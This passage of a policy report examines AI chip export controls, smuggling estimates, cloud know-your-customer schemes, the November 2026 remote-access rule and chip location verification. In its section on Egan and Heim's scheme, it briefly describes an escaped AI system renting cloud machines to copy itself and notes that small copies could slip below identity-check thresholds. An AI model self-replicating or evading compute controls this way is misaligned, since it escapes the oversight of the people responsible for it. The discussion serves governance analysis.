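Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, its researchers collected every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted each case for the chance that the allegation was false or that the chips never reached China, then scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China that journalists had found by the quantity each seemed to sell, then added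 an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave a median of 700,000.

The agreement between the methods is somewhat reassuring, but most of the range comes from a guess. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is discovered, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The implied total is eight times as high at 10 percent as at 80 percent. The export figures also depend heavily on two unproven cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged chips. Other published estimates are similar but not independent, because the dealer calculation borrows from the CNAS model.

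Trade statistics provide separate evidence of how well the controls have held. China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests AI hardware. However, the customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, and SemiAnalysis, the firm that did the analysis, sells the underlying data.

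SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range. However, SemiAnalysis published its estimate almost a year after Epoch AI's cut-off.

There is now little doubt that AI chips are being smuggled on a large scale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of this. In late November 2026, The Business Times described a GB300 rack, one of Nvidia's most powerful products, at a datacenter in China (*Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*). Days later, Jensen Huang admitted to Congress that some chips had ended up in China, but said Nvidia had not known (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*).

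### Enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a budget of $191 million in 2025 and spent about $55 million of it on enforcement. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported deals. The bureau's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as Congress and successive presidents gave it the job of enforcing sanctions on Russia and the new chip rules. The White House asked for $313 million for 2026, and CNAS argued that the increase would pay for itself in fines.

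More money might not have helped with Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. It had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the American government's request and could not find about 50,000 of them (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

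Officials had long known about Megaspeed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* summarises reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of the company after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and delayed adding it to a trade blacklist for months. The department blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, after newspapers had exposed Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Meanwhile, Megaspeed had imported another $787 million of Nvidia hardware after the date when Nvidia says it cut the company off, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

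BIS also has conflicting jobs, because it both approves exports and polices them. Its head pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Prosecutors have brought few large cases. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over a scheme that allegedly sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. Prosecutors seem to believe that most of the servers reached China, but the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that did. In Singapore, the head of a cloud company called Aperia has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. A plea deal in a smaller American case covered 1,776 chips.

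Grunewald sees a pattern in these cases, in which a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than it has any clear use for. The servers that reportedly went to a Bangkok firm in the Supermicro case would have needed over 100 megawatts, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of datacenter capacity. Anyone who had compared those figures would have had reason to question the order. But these are only the cases that somebody noticed, and smugglers who place smaller or more plausible orders may leave no such sign.

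This enforcement requires little information about ordinary people. Licence applications, customs entries and warehouse audits describe companies and shipments, and investigators turn to individuals only when they suspect smuggling. As a result, enforcement reveals little about how the chips are used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China is using its computing power without know-your-customer rules or something like them. CNAS recommends requiring exporters and owners to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip crosses a border or changes hands, and rewarding whistleblowers. The notifications would still cover only the chips and not their users' work, but the rewards would encourage employees to inform on their employers.

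### What China has

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or between 8 and 9 percent of the world total. This includes smuggled chips but excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented hardware together make up almost half of the computing power China uses. He also estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland under the new licences.

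Chinese production has not filled the gap. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Its leading model that year, the Ascend 910C, was roughly comparable to the H100, which Nvidia had released in 2022. Even if Huawei reached that limit, its output would have been less than a third of Epoch AI's central estimate of the total computing power that smugglers had brought in. Production has probably grown since, but the memory shortage and the equipment controls hold it back.

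Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Their past choices support this forecast. CNAS reports that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, and whose training hardware is public, used Chinese chips.

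Leading Chinese developers seem to want more chips than they can get. In Leong's interview *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (2026), Yang, who runs the Asia bureau of The Information, says that DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than compute to spend it on. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which nobody would pay if legal supply were sufficient. However, the Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that the shortage was not severe for everyone at the time.

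The controls have serious gaps but still limit China's access to AI chips. Nobody knows how much computing power China would have without them, because Chinese companies might have bought far more from Nvidia, or their government might have limited purchases anyway to support Huawei.

### Do controls slow rivals or speed up substitution?

Supporters of tight controls, including Anthropic, believe that AI may soon take over much of the work of building better AI, so even a short lead in computing power could be decisive. Rhodium Group points out that this argument also matters for safety. If American companies are to slow down at the frontier because it is dangerous, they need to know that Chinese companies aren't catching up.

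Huang and other critics reply that controls push China towards self-reliance and give up the influence that comes from selling to it. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about chips that China rents abroad, which the United States can monitor and cut off almost instantly. They think access to these chips also makes China slightly less motivated to use its own. In the state media article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), Chinese analysts also say that tighter controls could speed up the shift to domestic chips, but concede that the controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing power.

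Events of the last two years have weakened the claim that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American suppliers. When Washington permitted sales of the H20 and then the H200, Beijing restricted both. Critics of the controls may be right that Beijing learned from the first controls not to rely on American suppliers, but if so, selling more chips now will not undo that. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment have a stronger justification in any case, because they slow China's development of its own substitutes as well as its imports.

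Rhodium Group has modelled how many times more computing power would be installed in the United States than would be available in total to Chinese firms under a looser and a stricter policy. The looser policy lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. The stricter one enforces limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
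|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given level of Chinese production, the stricter policy preserves a larger lead. But the critics think that policy affects production. If strict controls caused strong Chinese production and loose ones kept it weak, the lead in 2030 would be fivefold either way, and strict controls would only have enlarged the lead in the years before. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, but they suggest that the benefit of controls is surest in the near term. That may be enough for someone who expects the decisive period to come before 2030.

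### Stopping a private group

A state needs millions of chips to compete at the frontier, so controls can set it back by cutting its total supply even if many chips still get through. Stopping a private group is a different problem because the group may need only a few hundred. With 325 H100s, it could reach the draft treaty's ban in 90 days. That is about one in every 68,000 of the world's H100-equivalents, and no export control has come close to that precision.

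Known smuggling deals were often larger. One broker handled a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s, enough chips to reach the European threshold in about four months. Reaching California's threshold in 90 days would take 32,500 chips, and among the cases that Epoch AI lists, only Supermicro and Megaspeed involved that many. Both allegedly relied on companies that could place orders worth billions of dollars.

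A private group would also lack the advantages that Chinese buyers have. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so dealers can advertise openly and their customers can install the chips in ordinary datacenters without fear of the local police. A group that had to hide from every government would find it harder to buy the chips, power them and recruit engineers. If all the major states cooperated, the black market would probably shrink, since Chinese demand sustains it.

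Under present law, though, most private groups don't need a black market. American export controls depend on where a chip is going and who owns the buyer, not on what the buyer intends to train. A well-funded group in the United States can order the hardware or rent it from a cloud company.

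## Can cloud providers vet customers without monitoring their work?

Unlike a company that sells chips, one that rents them out can see how much computing power each customer uses and can cut off the supply at any time. Some researchers and officials therefore want cloud companies to have know-your-customer (KYC) duties, as banks do. The companies would have to verify the identities of their largest customers and report some of them to the government.

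Until November 2026, American export controls largely did not cover renting computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not import H100 chips could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

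### Egan and Heim's scheme

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose a US scheme that would apply only above a threshold of total FLOP. They suggest starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached at the time. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. It might have to fall as algorithms become more efficient, but it could rise if society became better at coping with powerful models.

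Providers could apply the threshold without looking at anyone's work. They already count chip-hours to bill customers, and they can convert chip-hours into FLOP with the same arithmetic that developers use for the European threshold. Few customers would cross the threshold unnoticed, because a purchase worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team, and anyone who wants thousands of connected chips has to reserve them. For customers whose use grows gradually, Egan and Heim propose warnings at points such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the full threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

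This count is cruder than the European one because it covers everything a customer rents, including failed experiments. A developer's total use may be two to four times what the training run needs, so some companies would face checks even though none of their models had reached the threshold. That error seems tolerable if the only consequence is paperwork, but it would matter more if the same count were used to decide who could train a model.

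To pass the checks, a customer would supply its proof of incorporation, tax number, registered address and the names of its directors. It would also identify its key staff and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would collect the date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number of each of these staff and owners. It would check all this information against official registers, ask in general terms what the computing power was for, and find out whether the customer planned to sublet it.

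The provider would record each time it granted or refused computing power above the threshold, but it would report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include being on a sanctions list, having strong links to a country of concern, having unclear funding sources, and requesting far more computing power than leading models need.

A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could fine providers or order them to suspend a customer. Cloud companies understand their own systems much better than officials do, so Egan and Heim recommend bringing in outside experts and paying whistleblowers. They also want the US government to press other countries to adopt the same rules, first through diplomacy and, if that fails, by threatening to withhold chips.

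The scheme has a large gap because some leading AI companies, such as Google, train their models on their own chips and have no separate provider to vet them. Egan and Heim would like such companies to keep the same records about themselves, which in practice would be another form of self-reporting. They think this would probably need new presidential authority.

Egan and Heim also mention the danger that an AI system could behave like a computer worm and try to rent machines for copies of itself. An identity check could stop it because it is not a legal entity. But one copy may need only a few dozen chips, far too few to trigger a check at the GPT-4 level. Egan and Heim suggest combining their scheme with a lighter identity check for all cloud accounts, which would be a better barrier to an escaped system but would also cover millions of ordinary customers.

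### From the invoice to the code

Heim, Fist and colleagues later described four roles for cloud companies in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). As securers, providers would protect models and hardware from theft. As record keepers, they would show policymakers who uses large amounts of computing power, and as verifiers they would check what customers are doing with it. As enforcers, they would act against customers who break the rules. Providers can keep records using contracts and invoices, but they need some information about the work itself to verify what customers are doing.

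The table ranks what a provider could collect, from least to most intrusive.

| Information | Does the provider already hold it? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity and owners | In part, since large customers sign contracts | Who is renting, and personal details of a few people |
| Chip-hours bought | Yes, for billing | How much computing the customer does, and when |
| Coarse workload type | In part, from the chips and networking ordered | Whether the customer is probably training a model or running one |
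| Code and data | It may store them, but contracts or encryption usually stop it from reading them | What the customer is building, and often private facts about other people |

Identity checks come first because they reveal nothing about the customer's work, though a company director might reasonably object more to giving a home address than to disclosing how many chip-hours the company uses.

At the third row, monitoring compute becomes monitoring a customer. A provider can fill in the first two rows from its sales records without observing the machines. It can also roughly guess the workload from the order, because a customer who wants thousands of chips with very fast connections is probably going to train a model. For a better estimate, it has to watch how the customer uses the machines after the sale, for instance with the chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training.

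Egan and Heim say their scheme would not require access to a customer's code or data, or to any "system level insights". That is true of the threshold, but some of their other suggestions go beyond billing records. Providers would look for usage patterns that do not fit the customer's stated purpose. The possible warning signs also include internet addresses in a country of concern and large flows of data to or from it, which a provider can find only by examining traffic. Another warning sign is a director's current post at a research institution in such a country, so a company could become high-risk because of whom it hired.

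A government could leave these parts out. Officials would then learn that a named company had used enough computing power to train a frontier model, and they could ask the company about it. The records would not show whether it had trained a model or run a popular chatbot. Egan and Heim concede that customers' statements about their plans are hard to verify, particularly when the provider sells "confidential computing", a technology that prevents it from seeing customers' data.

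### The unfinished rule of 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities. The proposal implemented a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains. It would also have let the department restrict access for particular foreigners, or for people in particular foreign jurisdictions, according to the law firm Blank Rome.

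The proposal would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have had to report what they knew, and Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from wilful blindness. A provider therefore could not have avoided the duty by refusing to look. It is much less clear how closely it would have had to look, and a cautious company might have monitored its customers more than the department intended.

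The identity checks differed from Egan and Heim's scheme mainly in breadth. They had no compute threshold, so they would have applied to someone renting one small server. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, called the definition of cloud services "expansive" because it included proxy services and the systems that look up internet addresses. The checks were meant for foreigners, but a provider would have had to check every customer to know which ones were foreign.

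*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The rule lost part of its legal basis when President Trump rescinded Biden's order.

The House has taken a different approach by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled chips, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill would not itself set up a KYC scheme, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that implementing it would require more KYC checks.

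### The rule of 19 November 2026

The government then restricted some rentals without waiting for the bill. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a datacenter that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials decide each application case by case. The rule attaches a condition to the hardware, which American law already covered, so BIS did not have to abandon its old view that remote access is not an export.

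The condition still applies after the chips are delivered. If a datacenter later takes on a Chinese customer, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if someone else bought the chips. Datacenters that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), as Morrison Foerster explain. TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it 15,824 units. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s:

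12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

At 40 percent utilisation, that many H100s would perform roughly 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, enough to reach the European threshold for systemic risk. Reaching California's would take about a decade. President Biden's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was more generous to small buyers. It would have exempted orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100-equivalents in most countries, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

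The new limit applies to capacity, while the European and Californian thresholds apply to a running total of computation. A Chinese customer could stay just below the new limit indefinitely and, in about 39 days, finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty would ban training.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading one customer over several buildings, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers". These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

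The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the datacenter's customers are, because BIS sees a high risk there that chips will reach unauthorised users. The exemption for American-headquartered companies depends on monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or stricter licensing.

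The rental limit depends on who the customer is. A Chinese company can rent 800 H100s to forecast the weather only if the datacenter has a licence, while the limit would not apply to a French company renting 100,000 in Norway to train a dangerous model. This makes sense for a rule about military rivalry, since the Bureau of Industry and Security lists weapons development and cyber-espionage among its reasons, but it does very little about reckless developers or malicious groups based elsewhere.

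The headquarters test does have a privacy advantage, because to comply, an operator mostly needs to know who ultimately owns each customer and how many chips that customer uses (the first two rows of the table). But the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses videos on a social network or products in an online shop. An operator that relies on this exemption has to keep track of what its customer is running, because the customer could later use the same chips to train a language model.

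Control over the rule is unusually concentrated in the White House and the Treasury. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the National Security Council and the Treasury wrote the text and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The government announced the rule shortly before President Trump's trip to Asia to meet Xi Jinping. Because officials grant licences case by case, they could loosen the limit in trade talks without amending the rule.

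### Effects in the first weeks

Leading Chinese developers expect delays. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but people familiar with the matter say this could stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it into 2027. Z.AI was already late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers, so it is hard to say how much of the delay comes from the rule.

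*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that datacenters and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The country's 117 datacenters have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, and a Chinese tenant reaches the new limit with less than one megawatt. A former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen", while a property consultant said that investors had become more selective but had not left. Datacenters that mainly serve social media and online shopping may avoid the worst effects.

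Lenders seem to have reacted as well. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relays a Bloomberg report that four loans totalling $7.8 billion had run into delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Bloomberg did not report any cancelled deals. The Business Times also cites an index in which the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. The departure of Chinese customers may have caused the drop, but rental prices move for many reasons.

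China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures over the American data-center chip rule (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). Malaysia told its datacenters to comply, according to CNA (*Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). It is also considering its own law to supervise datacenters and the use of powerful chips, according to a Korean news report (박, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, 2026). The same report quotes Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, who expects the American rule to reduce demand for AI computing across the region.

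Morrison Foerster says the rule also makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier datacenter projects that served Chinese companies. These assertions matter to anyone who signed a contract relying on the 2009 opinion.

### Front companies

The most serious practical problem for any know-your-customer (KYC) scheme is a customer who rents computing power for someone else. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a datacenter in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Business Times. The United States blacklisted Speedmatrix, Megaspeed and five other related companies on 24 November, and Malaysia told datacenters to stop serving all seven.

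Egan and Heim expected customers to hide behind shell companies, as money launderers do. They argue that registers of beneficial owners make this harder, and that so few customers need frontier-scale computing power that officials could investigate suspicious ones individually. The second point is stronger, because an unknown firm that rents thousands of chips and sells no product of its own should stand out as much as the little-known buyers in the smuggling cases.

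But a middleman can be independent of the company it serves, linked to it only by a contract that an ownership register wouldn't show. The November rule covers indirect supply and requires datacenters to investigate indirect control as well as ownership, but a datacenter can discover such a contract only if the middleman discloses it or someone examines how the chips are being used. Evasion therefore pushes providers towards the third row of the table, even when lawmakers intended only the first two.

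A customer could also divide its work among several providers and stay below the limit at each. Ten unconnected datacenters with 700 H100s each could together perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about six weeks, if a developer could train across them efficiently. The sites might count as linked once the customer had connected them, but each operator would see only its own part. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the names two lists share. American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, so Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance.

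### Foreign providers, privacy and cost

Strict rules in one country may drive customers to another. Egan and Heim worried in 2023 that customers who care most about privacy would leave American clouds. They also opposed a blanket ban on Chinese rentals, partly because American companies would lose market share while China built its own capacity or found it elsewhere. They wanted to restrict only companies on the government's trade blacklist. The much broader November rule covers every company headquartered in China, although it requires a licence and does not ban rentals outright.

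The BIS rental limit also partly solves the problem of foreign providers, because it applies to American chips in any company's datacenter abroad. That will work as long as foreign clouds need those chips. The limit will not cover datacenters inside China that run on smuggled or domestic hardware. It also doesn't seem to cover Chinese customers of datacenters inside the United States, because BIS wrote it for exports to overseas sites. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to deal with computing power hosted in America.

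Cloud contracts generally forbid providers to examine a customer's work, and a European provider that sent an owner's home address to an American agency would have to comply with European data protection law. American law has traditionally protected records that a company holds about its customers less than papers the customers keep at home. A narrow KYC scheme would therefore be easier to defend if the statute itself specified which records officials may demand and how long providers must keep them. Without such limits, a later government could use the same scheme to demand more of the information listed in the table.

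The cost to small firms depends mainly on the threshold. Egan and Heim expect low costs because their scheme would affect few customers, and mostly providers as large as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. That reasoning does not apply to the 2024 proposal, which would have required even small hosting companies to write and maintain an identification programme. The November rule falls between the two. A datacenter could exceed the rule's limit with about $24 million of H100s at 2025 prices, so a fairly small operator may have to trace a customer's owners through several countries, and it is less likely than Amazon to have a compliance department that can do this.

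A lower threshold would catch more dangers but have greater drawbacks. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some models with military or biological uses need little computing power, but they think checking everyone who trains a model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. Their scheme would not detect a customer who spends $200 renting one processor to remove the safety features from an open-weight model.

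## Can AI chips prove compliance without revealing their users' work?

A cloud company's sales records show who rents its chips but not what they run. Some engineers propose getting the missing information from the chips themselves, through hardware-enabled mechanisms. These are functions of a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) that report on, prove or limit how people use the chip. Ideally, such a mechanism would let an official verify that a chip is outside China, or that a training run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, without revealing anything else.

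Most of these mechanisms exist only as designs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling compute and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. The on-chip mechanism closest to wide use checks the chip's location. Nvidia already offers a location check, and the US Congress may soon require something like it.

### Measuring distance by delay

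The check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip holds and sends it back, while the server times the exchange. The signature shows which chip replied. If the round trip takes a time t and signals travel at speed v, the distance D to the chip is at most:

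D = v × t ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and 200 km in optical fibre. If a server gets a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a signal, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server, or within 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre. Each extra server at a known location gives another circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

A cheat can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than light could carry it. GPS lacks this protection. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that researchers have fooled GPS with about $200 of equipment. GPS signals also may not reach chips inside a datacenter.

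The hard part is choosing what signal speed to assume. Qingdao, on the Chinese coast, is about 600 km from Seoul. To show that it is not in Qingdao, a chip in Seoul must answer a Seoul server within 4 milliseconds if officials assume light speed in a vacuum, or within 6 if they assume fibre. No chip in Qingdao could meet the stricter limit, but honest chips in Seoul will often miss it too because internet traffic takes detours. IAPS cites a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, cities 7,500 km apart. After some experiments with real delays, it expects honest chips to fail the strict test quite often, perhaps more than half the time. Officials could base the limit on normal internet delays instead, but then a smuggler with a private, uncongested fibre line might beat it.

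The best published location algorithms have a median error below 10 km when landmarks are plentiful and well placed. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that supports location checks, expects precision of about 50 miles (80 km). Either would usually be enough to identify the country a chip is in, except near a border, but not the building.

The chip sends only a signed reply. The operator of the landmark server that receives it also learns the delay and the network address, but nothing about the model or the data. The owner could reveal less by letting the chip answer only one landmark server. If a server in Frankfurt gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, officials know that the chip is not in China, but not which European country it is in.

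IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends pings from landmark servers, with physical inspections to follow up leads, but warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

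One weakness is that a smuggler can disconnect the chip from the internet, since training doesn't need a connection. Investigators then know only that the chip has stopped responding. That is still useful if a register shows who bought it, particularly when thousands of chips from the same order stop responding together. But chips also stop responding when they break or when customers put them in storage.

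Even a chip's correct location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks might have helped Nvidia find the 50,000 chips it could not account for at Megaspeed, but they would not have shown who was renting them.

### The Chip Security Act

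Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require advanced chips to have a "security mechanism" before export and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and physicist who has designed chips, originally also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, he told Reuters.

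The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 is milder. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require some mechanism that reveals illegal diversion of chips, but it could choose on-site audits instead of pings. The requirement would apply only to exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text only calls for "periodic" audits, so a smuggler could move the evidence first unless the visits are random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman has no legal training, but this objection doesn't depend on legal expertise.

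The American chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), a summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to questions.

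Other evidence supports Foster, at least on whether the method works. Alphabet reportedly uses a similar method to guard its own AI chips against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Engineers have also demonstrated delay checks on H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

Nvidia also has its own product, Fleet Intelligence, software announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across datacenters. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) would have to use it if they are outside the United States. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the tool is free and that Nvidia presents the requirement as a measure against smuggling and diversion.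 The tool combines readings from the servers with signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about half a percent of the frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts and that CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best.

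Nvidia has a conflict of interest in catching smugglers, because they are also its customers. CSET proposes having an independent operator, certified by BIS, run the landmark and reporting servers. It also proposes letting companies try different methods before BIS mandates any.

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker who had to approve the plan, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so the act will probably become law, but negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December.

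### The dispute over backdoors

Foreign buyers may not believe that a tracking function does only what its maker says. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions but published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer also argued against adding kill switches, saying that hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

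Beijing was trying to promote domestic chips at the time, so its accusation is weak evidence of a real flaw. But it shows how easily a government can use a tracking law as a reason to distrust American hardware. In July 2026, when Congress moved to add the three bills to the defence package, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

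The Center for AI Safety replies that location software would be open to examination and under the owner's control, unlike a backdoor, which is hidden and undocumented. It also says the act prohibits kill switches, but the wording it quotes, from before the March revision, only bars reading the act as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch". A company could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require one.

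Reporting a chip's location is quite different from shutting it down remotely, but both functions need a trusted channel to the outside and firmware that somebody can update. An owner may therefore worry that a chip built to report its location will later be changed to accept shutdown orders. Publishing the firmware would let outsiders confirm what the code does, but the owner would also need evidence that the chip runs only that code. To get that evidence, a Chinese buyer would have to rely on keys that Nvidia put into the chip.

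### Licences that expire

Some researchers propose a kind of kill switch. A chip would work only while it held a valid licence, and the licensing authority could refuse to renew it.

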